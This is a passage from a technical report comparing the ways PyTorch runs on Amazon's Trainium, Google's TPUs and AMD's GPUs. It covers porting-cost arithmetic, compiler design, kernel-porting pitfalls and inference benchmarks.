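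Lower cost was already an argument for the first generation of Trainium, which El-Shabani, Huang and colleagues at Amazon presented in *Distributed training of large language models on AWS Trainium* as a cheaper way to train language models than machines with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Yet large customers hardly used Trainium in 2023, so a low price per calculation evidently wasn't enough when they expected porting their code to be expensive.

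Deepgram's figures, Amazon's demonstration and the coding-agent benchmark do not compare the time and cost of training the same ordinary PyTorch model on Trainium with TorchNeuron and on a current Nvidia GPU. Many teams need this comparison, and for now those that want to train on Trainium will have to make it themselves.

### When does a move pay?

Let B be the yearly bill for some piece of work on a company's current chips, and let g be the gain in output per dollar on the new ones. The same work then costs B / (1 + g), so the company saves this much each year:

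B × (1 − 1 / (1 + g))

An 11% gain, the low end of Deepgram's range, cuts the bill by 9.9%. A 70% gain cuts it by 41.2%, because work that used to cost a dollar now costs $1 / 1.7, or about 59 cents.

Suppose the port takes two engineers six months, and each costs $300,000 a year including overheads. The port then costs $300,000. A company with a bill of $1 million a year would recover that in about three years if it saves about $99,000 a year, or in about nine months if it saves about $412,000 a year, counting from the day it switches.

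In general, if the port costs C, the payback time in years is

C × (1 + g) / (g × B)

The table gives the payback times for gains of 11% and 70%, in that order. Its port costs correspond to about two, twelve and forty months of one engineer's work.

| Yearly bill | Port costs $50,000 | Port costs $300,000 | Port costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 years / 15 months | 30 years / 7 years | 101 years / 24 years |
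| $1 million | 6 months / 6 weeks | 3 years / 9 months | 10 years / 2.4 years |
| $10 million | 18 days / 4 days | 4 months / 4 weeks | 12 months / 3 months |

A company with a bill of $10 million should probably move even if the gain is small and the port is expensive, as long as the results are sound. A company with a bill of $100,000 should move only if the port is very cheap. This is awkward for Amazon because the small teams that benefit most from not having to rewrite their code also have the least to save.

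TorchNeuron mainly reduces the cost of porting. With a bill of $1 million a year and a gain of 11%, cutting that cost from $300,000 to $50,000 shortens the payback from three years to six months, even though the chip is no faster. But Deepgram's gains came after months of tuning. A team that skips the tuning to save money may gain less, or even find that Trainium costs more per unit of work than its old chips.

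The bill in the formula should cover only the work that moves. If a speech company spends $1 million a year but only 30% of that is for offline transcription, spending $300,000 to port that work takes ten years to pay back at a gain of 11%, or about two and a half years at 70%.

Upkeep matters most when the gain is small. Someone has to test new versions of TorchNeuron and keep the model working on them. If this costs $50,000 a year, the payback period in the first example grows from three years to six, while the nine-month payback period grows to ten months.

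The company also has to recover its money before it replaces the model. To recover the cost within L years, ignoring upkeep, it needs a gain of at least

g = C / (B × L − C)

A company with a $300,000 port and an annual computing bill of $1 million needs a gain of 43% to break even in one year, or 18% to break even in two. This is one reason to move finished models before research projects. Chen and Patel note that model designs change much more slowly in inference than in training, where researchers constantly try variations. Suppose a research group spends $1 million a year on training, and adapting each new design to Trainium costs $50,000. If the group changes its design every six months and gains 11%, it saves $49,500 per design, slightly less than the cost of adapting it.

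A working Trainium version can also help cover the cost of the port by giving a team leverage to negotiate a lower GPU price. A 10% discount on a $1 million annual GPU bill saves $100,000 a year, about as much as moving to Trainium would save with an 11% gain in performance per dollar.

A company can use TorchNeuron for a short trial before paying for a full port. Suppose it expects to use its model for two years, has the same $1 million bill and $300,000 port, and thinks gains of 11% and 70% are equally likely. If it ports without a trial, it will either lose $102,000 or come out $524,000 ahead. A $20,000 trial that reveals the gain in advance would let it avoid the loss. Since the chance of that loss is 50%, the trial is worth $51,000 on average, well over its cost. In practice a trial is less reliable, because much of the gain may appear only after the tuning that the company is deciding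 whether to pay for.

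## How do Google's TPUs support PyTorch?

PyTorch programs run on TPUs, Google's AI chips, through a backend called TorchTPU. Google developed it with Meta and released the source code on October 20, 2026, the same week as Amazon's TorchNeuron. TorchTPU replaces PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020 and which Amazon's earlier packages also relied on.

### Why did PyTorch come late to TPUs?

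Google designed the TPU for its own services and programmed it with its own frameworks, first TensorFlow and later JAX. Early TensorFlow programs described a whole calculation as a graph before running any of it, so the XLA compiler received the complete graph. In JAX, developers write a calculation as a Python function, and JAX can also pass XLA a graph of the entire function.

TPUs depend on such a compiler more than GPUs do. A GPU core can switch to another group of threads while one group waits for data. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the TensorCores that do a TPU's matrix arithmetic are single-threaded. The compiler therefore has to plan ahead so that data arrives on time, which is hard when PyTorch's eager mode supplies one operator at a time.

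Google's own researchers had JAX, so the people who needed PyTorch were mostly outside customers. Google Cloud still presents JAX as the choice for "maximum performance and flexibility" on TPUs, and PyTorch as the option for people who already use it.

### How does PyTorch/XLA work?

PyTorch/XLA makes a PyTorch program look like a JAX program to the compiler by recording operators and running them later. In this training loop, the model and data are already on the TPU:

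```
for step, (x, y) in enumerate(loader):
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = criterion(model(x), y)
    if step % 100 == 0:
        print(loss.item())
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    torch_xla.sync()
```

For most batches, each operator in the Python loop only adds an entry to a graph, along with the sizes of its tensors, instead of calculating a result. At `torch_xla.sync()`, which older programs call `mark_step()`, PyTorch/XLA ends the graph and checks whether it has compiled an identical one before. If it hasn't, XLA compiles the graph. The chip then runs it. For the next batch, Python records all the operators again, and PyTorch/XLA finds the executable in its cache.

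The print line breaks this pattern. On every hundredth batch, Python has to print the loss before it reaches `sync`, so PyTorch/XLA has to compile and run a separate graph that ends at the loss. If that takes two minutes, the developer waits two minutes for the first print. Moving the print below `sync` avoids the extra graph because the chip has calculated the loss by then, but a developer used to ordinary PyTorch would have no reason to expect this. PyTorch's *Eager Mode + Compile API* acknowledges that the approach often confuses users.

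Tensors that change size within the program also cause delays, even when every batch has the same size. The line `kept = x[x > 0]` keeps only the positive numbers in a tensor. One batch might have 812 of them and the next 790. PyTorch/XLA must compute this count before it can continue, and XLA then compiles the operators that follow for that size. The program may pause on almost every batch although its code never changes. Developers can keep the size constant by replacing the other numbers with zeros instead of removing them.

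Recording a graph also takes time, even when there is nothing to compile. If Python can't record the next graph before the chip finishes the current one, the chip has to wait. The PyTorch/XLA project measured this with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a v5p-256 group of TPUs. It used model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A build of the same software that recorded graphs faster raised MFU from 33% to 39%, so the same chips did 18% more training in the same time.

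Google later added an experimental eager mode to PyTorch/XLA. In PyTorch's test on one TPU v4-8, a small language model trained at 65 tokens a second in eager mode and 147 with recording. ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, ran in eager mode at about 1% of its compiled speed. The developers recommended eager mode for debugging and preparing data, not for the main training loop.

### What is different about TorchTPU?

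According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), Google started TorchTPU in mid-2025 because PyTorch/XLA had failed to keep up with PyTorch. Basile and colleagues described the new backend publicly on April 7, 2026, but developers couldn't download the code until October.

TorchTPU's design closely resembles TorchNeuron's. It uses PyTorch's PrivateUse1 slot under the name "tpu". For torch.compile, it captures graphs with TorchDynamo, translates them into StableHLO and sends them to XLA, bypassing TorchInductor. Basile and colleagues chose XLA because it has been used on TPUs for years and can overlap arithmetic with communication between chips. XLA is open source, but Google has distributed its TPU code generator only in compiled form. Developers who find a fault in that generator are in much the same position as Amazon's customers who find one in neuronx-cc.

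*TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), presented at a PyTorch conference in Paris in April, showed one training script in versions for Nvidia's GPUs, PyTorch/XLA and TorchTPU. Moving from a GPU to TorchTPU changed three lines, all of which named the device. The PyTorch/XLA version needed hardly any more changes, apart from `mark_step()` at the end of the loop. But most of the difficulty with PyTorch/XLA came after the script had started, so the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how hard a port will be.

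TorchTPU has three eager modes:

- Debug mode runs one operator at a time and waits for each to finish, so an error appears at the line that caused it.
- Strict mode also runs operators singly but lets Python continue while the TPU works, as PyTorch does on a GPU.
- Fused mode, also called DeferAndFuse, holds operators back briefly and combines them into larger pieces.

Fused mode brings back the recording that made PyTorch/XLA confusing, but TorchTPU decides for itself where each piece ends, and developers can switch to strict or debug mode when they need to find a mistake. Van Greunen and colleagues measured how many seconds one step took in each mode, without tuning the models:

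| Model and task | Debug | Strict | Fused | torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training, 1 TPU | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass only, 1 TPU | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 1 TPU | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 8 TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Fusing made the steps 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as in strict mode. But the smallest model trained about six times as fast with torch.compile as it did with fusing, so a developer who stays in eager mode can waste most of the chip's capacity. These figures date from six months before the public release.

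### Training on many chips

PyTorch/XLA required every chip in a group to run exactly the same program, but in real scripts the processes often differ slightly. For example, one process may do extra work such as writing a log.

Suppose eight TPUs train a model and the first also adds up some numbers for a log. If the software records operators to run later, this addition can end up in the same graph as a step in which the chips exchange data. XLA then compiles a different program for the first chip than for the others. The programs may start the exchange at different points, which can leave all eight chips waiting for one another forever.

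TorchTPU avoids this by putting each exchange into a separate small graph that is the same on every chip. Scripts that use PyTorch's standard methods for spreading a model over many chips, including FSDP and DTensor, can therefore still differ slightly between processes. However, TorchTPU has to end a fused sequence before every exchange, which leaves XLA less to optimise. This may be why torch.compile was no faster than fused mode in the test on eight TPUs.

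### Writing kernels for TPUs

Developers usually write custom kernels for TPUs in Pallas, a language that came out of JAX. As PyTorch's developers explain, it lets programmers fuse operations without relying on XLA and control how a kernel reads memory. TorchTPU accepts Pallas kernels as PyTorch functions:

```
@pallas.custom_kernel(lambda a, b: torch.empty_like(a))
def add(a_ref, b_ref, out_ref):
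    out_ref[...] = a_ref[...] + b_ref[...]
```

The first line tells PyTorch that the result has the same size and number format as `a`. The last line reads both inputs, adds them and writes the result. A developer can then call `add(a, b)` on ordinary PyTorch tensors. Developers can call calculations written in JAX in a similar way, so PyTorch users can use code that JAX users have written for TPUs over several years. Pallas kernels already exist for FlashAttention and for the uneven matrix multiplications in mixture-of-experts models.

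The October release also supports Helion, a kernel language from the PyTorch project. Helion kernels look much like PyTorch code and run on both GPUs and TPUs. Helion matters more for lock-in than Pallas does, because a team that rewrites a CUDA kernel in Helion can still run it on Nvidia's chips. The team would still have to check how fast the kernel runs on each chip.

### Which models run, and what slows them down?

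In April, van Greunen and colleagues reported an automated test of 4,315 models from Hugging Face. Of these, 2,968 (69%) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 used operators that TorchTPU lacked, and 19 revealed bugs in TorchTPU. The remaining 1,039 failed because of the test script, the system or the models themselves. Without those 1,039, about 91% worked.

Only 14 missing operators caused all 289 failures, so Google could fix many models at once with little work. By October TorchTPU supported about 450 core operators, and Simpson reports that Google had validated the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models without changes to their code.

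A PyTorch model that runs on TPUs may still suit GPUs better. Transformers divide attention among several "heads", and many models give each head 64 numbers per token. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when this number is 128 or 256, so heads of 64 leave part of the matrix unit idle. A team designing a new model can use 32 heads of 128 numbers instead of 64 heads of 64, which keeps the total the same. But changing the heads of a trained model requires retraining it, whichever backend the team uses.

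Compilation was the other main weakness in April. TorchTPU compiled operators when a program first used them, and new input sizes caused further delays. Google was preparing a library of precompiled kernels to shorten the first step. It also planned to use "bounded dynamism", which lets XLA compile code for any size up to a limit. A chatbot could then use one executable for every prompt of up to 4,096 tokens, instead of compiling several versions and padding prompts to fit them.

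### How fast is PyTorch on TPUs?

Van Greunen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B at 0.68 batches a second on 8 TPUs and 21.54 on 256, which is 99% of a perfect 32-fold increase. The test lasted only ten steps and used random data.

Training scaled well, but the eight TPUs in the smaller group used very little of their capacity. With 16 texts of 2,056 tokens in each batch, they processed about 22,000 tokens a second. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so the group performed about 170 trillion operations a second in total. A single chip of the generation tested, Ironwood, can in theory perform over 2,000 trillion a second in a 16-bit format.

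Google's later results are much better. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese article on the October release, reports an MFU of up to 52% for training Qwen3-8B with TorchTPU and TorchTitan, and nearly linear scaling to 8,192 Ironwood chips.

The closest comparison for JAX comes from *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The team used MaxText, Google's JAX-based training software, to train a model that the Allen Institute for AI originally trained with PyTorch on GPUs. The new version matched the original on held-out tests, and MFU reached 57.4%, only about a tenth above TorchTPU's best figure. The models differ and both figures are peaks, so the gap for any one model could be larger or smaller.

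The best evidence comparing TPUs with Nvidia's chips is on inference. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, using FP8 on all three. On Qwen 3.5 397B, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar. The test used single requests, but Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) note in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that many TPU customers had asked for results on long sessions with AI agents, where more of the spending is going.

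The result reflects specially optimised Pallas kernels as well as the chip, so a developer who only changes "cuda" to "tpu" shouldn't expect the same result. It also came while vLLM was changing its TPU software. The earlier plug-in translated PyTorch models into JAX, a step that TorchTPU was replacing.

In its October announcement, Google said that Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI company, raised its output on 1,000 older TPUs from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens a day by using software that distributes requests among servers more efficiently. This fourfold increase has little to do with TorchTPU, and it doesn't show how TPUs compare with GPUs because the company used TPUs both before and after.

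### Who uses TorchTPU, and what does Meta gain?

TorchTPU's public release was version 0.2.0, according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026). Developers usually give such low numbers to early software, and Simpson describes TorchTPU as in active development. But some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production, for both training and inference. PyTorch/XLA users will eventually have to switch to TorchTPU, since PyTorch announced in May that it would replace PyTorch/XLA once public.

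TorchTPU is a backend for ordinary PyTorch, although *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) calls it an alternative version. Wheatley also notes that Google worked with Hugging Face and the startups behind vLLM and SGLang. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, developers can now put a model on a TPU by setting `device_map="tpu"`.

Meta's PyTorch team has worked on TorchTPU since the project began. Jana van Greunen, who directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, said the company needs to run language models, as well as advertising and recommendation systems, on several kinds of hardware. Meta is also a TPU customer, and TorchTPU lets it run its PyTorch programs on the chips and report problems directly to the engineers.

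Most of PyTorch's maintainers work for Meta, which now needs PyTorch to run well on TPUs. This gives Google an advantage that is hard for Amazon to match. But Meta wants several chip suppliers, so it could also help AMD or Amazon.

### Where can developers get TPUs?

Most developers have to rent TPUs from Google Cloud. Its *Cloud TPU release notes* describe flex-start, an option introduced in preview in March 2025 that provides TPUs for up to seven days without a long-term reservation. A week is long enough to test whether a model runs and roughly how fast. Customers who need chips on a particular date can check availability and request them up to 120 days ahead.

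Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs, so a customer can compare them with TPUs without moving its data to another cloud. In November, Google (2026) published training benchmarks for both Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell.

A few very large companies can get TPUs outside Google's data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Google has sold TPUs to external customers for the first time. Shan and colleagues list Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers. Google began selling its chips before Amazon, which plans to sell Trainium systems by the end of 2027. But a hospital or university that wants a few chips in its own building is still likely to buy Nvidia's.

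*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips on November 9, bringing the number of new TPU systems in a year to four. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) reports that both are due in 2027. Teams with ordinary PyTorch code can leave most of the work of supporting new chips to Google, but teams with hand-tuned Pallas kernels may have to retune them.

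## How does AMD's ROCm support PyTorch, and how do the three routes compare?

AMD supports PyTorch by imitating CUDA. Its ROCm software platform has counterparts to CUDA's language, libraries and tools, often with nearly the same names. A PyTorch program can therefore run on an AMD GPU with its device still set to "cuda". AMD's chips, like Nvidia's, are GPUs with many small cores that each run many threads, so a CUDA kernel's way of dividing up the work usually suits them. Amazon and Google couldn't easily take this approach because their chips work so differently from Nvidia's.

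### How does HIP resemble CUDA?

Developers program AMD's GPUs in HIP, a version of C++ that AMD modelled on CUDA. This piece of CUDA code doubles n numbers:

```
__global__ void scale(float* x, float factor, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] = factor * x[i];
}

cudaMalloc(&gpu_x, bytes);
cudaMemcpy(gpu_x, x, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(gpu_x, 2.0f, n);
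cudaDeviceSynchronize();
```

The first four lines are the kernel, and each thread that runs it doubles one number. The other lines reserve memory on the GPU, copy the numbers there, start the kernel with 256 threads in each block, and wait for it to finish. To convert the program to HIP, a developer leaves the kernel unchanged and replaces "cuda" with "hip" in the function names, so `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`.

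AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* describes two of its HIPIFY tools, which make these replacements automatically. One, hipify-perl, searches for patterns in the text, so it works even on code that doesn't compile. The other, hipify-clang, analyses the program as a compiler would. It is more powerful but needs a working CUDA installation.

Developers can also scan a project first to see how much of it the tools can convert. In AMD's example, a scan of one of Nvidia's sample programs finds 15 references to convert in 512 lines, and no warnings. The program is short and simple, and a scan can't show whether the converted version will be correct or fast.

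Some CUDA features have no counterpart in HIP. For example, a CUDA kernel can start other kernels, but AMD's *HIP C++ language extensions* says that HIP doesn't support this. A program that searches a tree by starting a new kernel for each promising branch would have to start each round of the search from the CPU instead.

### Why does PyTorch call an AMD GPU "cuda"?

PyTorch contains a lot of CUDA code, which its developers convert with HIP to produce a separate version for AMD's GPUs. In this version, a call to `torch.mm` on the device "cuda" takes the usual route through PyTorch but ends at AMD's matrix library instead of Nvidia's.

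PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021) explains that the developers deliberately kept the `torch.cuda` functions so that existing programs would need few changes, if any. PyTorch doesn't accept "rocm" or "hip" as device names. Similarly, a script that trains on several AMD GPUs specifies "nccl", and PyTorch uses AMD's equivalent.

Many scripts begin by calling `torch.cuda.is_available()`, which returns True on an AMD GPU, so they run as usual. However, a package that relies on this check can load a kernel that only works on Nvidia's chips. The package's author can prevent this by also checking `torch.version.hip`, but an author who has only used Nvidia's GPUs may not think to do so.

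The same setting can also produce different numbers on the two makers' chips. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding 32-bit numbers first. The PyTorch setting that turns it on also works on AMD's MI300 chips, but the results differ from Nvidia's because of the hardware, according to PyTorch. A team that moves to AMD without changing its code still has to check its results.

### AMD's counterparts to Nvidia's libraries

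AMD has counterparts to most of the libraries and tools that CUDA programs use:

| Purpose | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt |
| Common neural-network steps | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Moving data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| Fourier transforms | cuFFT | rocFFT |
| Sparse matrices | cuSPARSE | rocSPARSE |
| Building blocks for custom kernels | CUTLASS | Composable Kernel |
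| Reading files directly into GPU memory | cuFile | hipFile |
| Timeline of CPU and GPU activity | Nsight Systems | ROCm Systems Profiler |
| Analysis of a single kernel | Nsight Compute | ROCm Compute Profiler |

Several of AMD's libraries come in two versions, whose names begin with "hip" and "roc". The "roc" libraries can use features that only AMD's chips have, and AMD recommends them for programs that will run on its GPUs.

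Some of AMD's counterparts are much newer than Nvidia's originals. hipFile, for example, is still at version 0.6. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) announced that PyTorch's functions for reading files into GPU memory now work with hipFile. Previously, PyTorch programs that used these functions on Nvidia's GPUs needed another method on AMD's.

### Groups of 32 threads and groups of 64

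A program can still go wrong after HIPIFY has translated every function name. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that carry out the same instruction together. AMD's data-centre GPUs up to the MI355X, its main AI chip of the past year, use groups of 64. Kernels often depend on the group size because threads in a group can exchange data quickly.

Suppose a kernel has to pick out the positive numbers in a list and write them next to one another. Each thread examines one number. The group then records the results in a 32-bit number called `votes`, with a 1 for every thread that found a positive number. To work out where to write its own number, each thread counts the 1s that belong to earlier threads:

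```
lane = threadIdx.x % warpSize;
position = __popc(votes & ((1 << lane) - 1));
```

Here `lane` is the thread's place in its group, and `__popc` counts 1s. For thread 5, `1 << 5` is 32. Subtracting 1 gives 31, or 11111 in binary, so the thread counts only the votes of threads 0 to 4. If threads 0, 2 and 3 found positive numbers, thread 5 writes to position 3, the first free place.

On an MI355X, `lane` goes up to 63. Thread 40 calculates `1 << 40`, which doesn't fit in 32 bits. According to AMD's porting guide, the result is 0. Subtracting 1 then sets all 32 bits, and the same happens for every thread from 32 to 63. If all 64 numbers are positive, threads 0 to 31 write to the correct positions, but the other 32 threads all write to position 32 and overwrite one another. The kernel returns 33 numbers instead of 64 and reports no error.

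The developer can fix this by writing `1ull`, which makes the 1 a 64-bit number, and by storing and counting the votes in 64 bits. A large project may contain many such lines, and some are harder to recognise.

ServeTheHome explains that AMD's consumer GPUs switched to groups of 32 in 2019, so the faulty kernel could pass tests on a developer's desktop computer and fail in the data centre.

AMD has now made the same switch in its newest data-centre chip, the MI455X. In its white paper on the chip, AMD says that smaller groups waste less time when threads take different branches of a program. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, which examines AMD's compiler code, found that AMD's new accelerator family runs only in groups of 32. The switch will make CUDA code easier to port, but kernels written specifically for groups of 64 may need changing again.

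### Hand-tuned kernels

Kernels that engineers have tuned for speed are harder to convert than ordinary ones. For example, a CUDA kernel can ask the compiler to leave enough room on each core for at least two blocks of 256 threads. HIP has the same instruction, but its second number counts groups of threads per execution unit, not blocks per core. For a data-centre chip with groups of 64, AMD's formula gives

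2 × 256 / (64 × 2) = 4

so the developer has to change the 2 to a 4. Otherwise the kernel will still give correct results but may run more slowly.

Many of the fastest CUDA kernels also contain passages in PTX, Nvidia's assembly language, which AMD's compiler can't translate. A developer can sometimes replace a PTX instruction with a similar one for AMD's chips, but other instructions control hardware that the AMD chip may not have. For example, kernels for Nvidia's H100 use PTX to start a unit that copies whole tiles of a matrix in the background. AMD's MI455X has a comparable unit, the Tensor Data Mover, but the MI355X doesn't, so the developer has to arrange the copying another way. That can mean redesigning the kernel, because much of its speed comes from copying and calculating at the same time.

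AMD maintains its own library of tuned AI kernels, AITER, so most customers don't have to tune kernels themselves. They still depend on AMD to tune the ones their models need.

### Packages that arrive late

Packages that contain CUDA kernels tend to reach AMD's users late. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes several cases in software for serving language models. LMCache, for example, saves the KV cache so that later requests can reuse it. One of its features relied on FlashInfer, which only works with CUDA, so developers had to write replacements for three kernels before the feature could run on AMD's GPUs.

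LMCache was also harder to install on AMD's GPUs, because users had to compile the source code instead of downloading a ready-made version as Nvidia's users could. SemiAnalysis and AMD have since published a version for AMD's GPUs, but the standard command, `pip install lmcache`, still installs the one for CUDA. Mooncake, which moves stored keys and values between machines, had no ready-made AMD version either until an AMD engineer ran into the problem while testing.

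ROCm itself can cause a delay. CUDA has a function that copies many pieces of memory in one call, and HIP had no equivalent until ROCm 7.14. Without one, vLLM had to copy stored keys and values between the CPU and the GPU one piece at a time. In tests with the MiniMax M3 model, Nvidia's best configurations used CPU memory as extra storage with more than 20 simultaneous sessions, but none of AMD's best configurations did. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* notes that a chip's specifications wouldn't reveal this kind of problem.

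The case also shows a weakness of AMD's strategy. When Nvidia adds a useful function to CUDA, programs that use it may not work properly on AMD's GPUs until AMD copies it.

### What does Triton change?

Developers can avoid some of these problems by writing kernels in Triton instead of CUDA. This Triton kernel does the same job as the CUDA kernel above:

```
@triton.jit
def scale(x, factor, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
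    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    inside = i < n
    values = tl.load(x + i, inside)
    tl.store(x + i, factor * values, inside)
```

The CUDA kernel describes what one thread does with one number, while the Triton kernel describes what happens to a whole block of, say, 1,024 numbers. Because the Triton kernel doesn't mention threads, the compiler for each chip can divide the numbers among groups of 32 or 64 threads. To pack positive numbers together, a Triton programmer would request a running count of them. The compiler would generate the code that does the counting across threads, so the programmer would have no reason to write the faulty line from the earlier example.

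Most PyTorch users benefit from Triton without writing Triton code, because TorchInductor generates Triton kernels for both AMD and Nvidia GPUs. AMD supplies its own version of the underlying Triton compiler. AMD users can therefore benefit from improvements to TorchInductor, unlike users of TorchNeuron and TorchTPU.

PyTorch's standard attention function also uses Triton kernels by default on AMD's GPUs. These kernels come from a precompiled collection called AOTriton. LMCache's developers also chose Triton for their replacement kernels.

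A Triton kernel that runs on both makers' GPUs won't necessarily be fast on both, because the best block size depends on the chip. On the day the model Kimi K3 came out, vLLM could run it on the MI355X if requests were short. But the AITER and Triton kernels performed so badly on long sessions that Quilici and colleagues called vLLM "completely unusable" for such sessions during the first week.

Triton is also less helpful to a team that wants to leave GPUs, because the team would have to rewrite its kernels in NKI for Trainium, or in Pallas or Helion for TPUs.

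### How good is ROCm in 2026?

ROCm had a poor reputation two years ago. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that bugs in AMD's software made it impossible to train models on the MI300X without special fixes. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) followed with a six-month comparison of the two makers' chips for inference, and found that the better chip depended on the task. It also criticised gaps in ROCm's automated testing and the high price of renting AMD's GPUs.

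AMD has since released new versions quickly. It started 2026 with ROCm 7.2, then released 10.1 on October 5 and 10.2 on November 18. The latest version supports PyTorch 2.15, one version newer than TorchNeuron supports, and recent versions of vLLM and SGLang. But frequent releases also mean more maintenance. In ROCm 10.2, AMD changed the meaning of an option in one of its profilers, so engineers have to update old scripts that use it.

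AMD also supports ROCm on many desktop graphics cards and laptop processors, and some of these can run PyTorch on Windows. A student can therefore learn to program AMD's chips on an ordinary computer, as students have long done with Nvidia's. That isn't possible with Trainium or TPUs, which students have to rent.

Better software has made the same chips much faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* found that the MI355X's peak output on the model Qwen3.5 rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second per GPU between February and May 2026. The gain came from new AITER kernels and from spreading each copy of the model over fewer GPUs.

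AMD also did well in MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which chip makers submit their own results. StorageReview reports that the MI355X produced 100,282 tokens a second on Llama 2 70B, 3.1 times as many as AMD's previous chip. The MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in the version of the test that doesn't count response times. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so AMD has had a long time to tune its software for it.

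A harder test is AgentX, for which Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 recorded sessions of an AI coding agent. In the DeepSeek tests, half of the requests were longer than 88,000 tokens. They published these results in August 2026:

| Model | Software | Result for the MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang on AMD, vLLM on Nvidia | Level with the B200 on performance per dollar until August 21, then behind |
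| Kimi K3 | AMD's ATOM, vLLM on Nvidia | Ahead of the GB300 on performance per dollar when answers took 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | Up to 5 times the cost per token at 150 tokens a second per user |
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang on both | Less than a twentieth of Nvidia's performance at 90 tokens a second per user |

Quilici and colleagues calculate that, at the speed used for the GLM result, Nvidia's GPUs would be cheaper even if AMD gave its chips away, because customers would still have to pay for power and hosting. But the ratios for GLM and Qwen each apply at one fairly high speed, and AMD does better at other speeds.

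The Qwen result is surprising after AMD's fivefold improvement earlier in the year. That improvement was on single requests of about 8,000 tokens. Quilici and colleagues say AMD's managers had rewarded engineers for tuning performance on short requests and had neglected long sessions. In a long session, an agent repeatedly sends almost the same text, so speed depends heavily on reusing stored keys and values.

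AMD's own serving software, ATOM, had a serious fault of this kind. In one test, it reused only 5.6% of the text it had already processed. After AMD changed which parts ATOM kept, the figure rose to 96.45%. The chip was the same in both cases, so the original result understated what the chip could do.

Customers can't always get ATOM's best results. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production, and Quilici and colleagues explain that it lacks many features. The vLLM and SGLang results are therefore a better guide for most companies, at least until AMD moves ATOM's improvements into those engines.

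The choice of settings also matters. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD uses SemiAnalysis' data from March to argue that the MI355X costs less per token than the GB300 when both use 8-bit numbers and neither predicts several tokens at once. AMD chose conditions that favour its chip, since Nvidia's customers can use 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction. But those conditions may suit a company that wants to avoid the loss of quality from 4-bit numbers.

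The DeepSeek comparison changed within a week because of improvements to vLLM, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls its result a snapshot, so a company considering AMD should look up its own model in the latest public results. The tests cover only inference, so they don't show whether AMD has fixed the training problems of 2024.

### The three routes compared

| | TorchNeuron | TorchTPU | ROCm |
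|---|---|---|---|
| How it joins PyTorch | Separate package, through PrivateUse1 | Separate package, through PrivateUse1 | Part of PyTorch, in place of CUDA |
| What the user changes | Device name to "neuron", and the backend for torch.compile | Device name to "tpu" | Usually only the installed version of PyTorch |
| Eager mode | Compiles each operator on first use, with optional fusion | Compiles operators on first use, in a choice of three modes | Mostly runs ready-made kernels, as on Nvidia's GPUs |
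| torch.compile | StableHLO, then Amazon's neuronx-cc | StableHLO, then XLA | TorchInductor and Triton |
| Changing shapes | Compiles again for each size | Compiles again for new sizes; Google plans code that covers a range | Can compile code that covers a range |
| Custom kernels | NKI | Pallas or Helion | HIP, Triton or Helion |
| Open parts | Backend and kernel library | Backend and most of XLA | Compilers, libraries and most other software |
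| Closed parts | Graph compiler and runtime | Code generator for TPUs | Firmware |
| Maturity | Public beta since October 2026 | Version 0.2.0 in October 2026, with some large customers in production | In PyTorch for over five years, but with uneven performance |
| Where to get the chips | AWS only, until about the end of 2027 | Google Cloud, or direct sales to a few very large customers | Several clouds, server makers and computer shops |

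ROCm's advantage with changing shapes has limits, because developers can also write GPU software that recompiles for each size. SGLang's developers found a kernel that recompiled for nearly every new text length. They changed it to accept the length as an ordinary number at run time, which raised output by 27% in one test.

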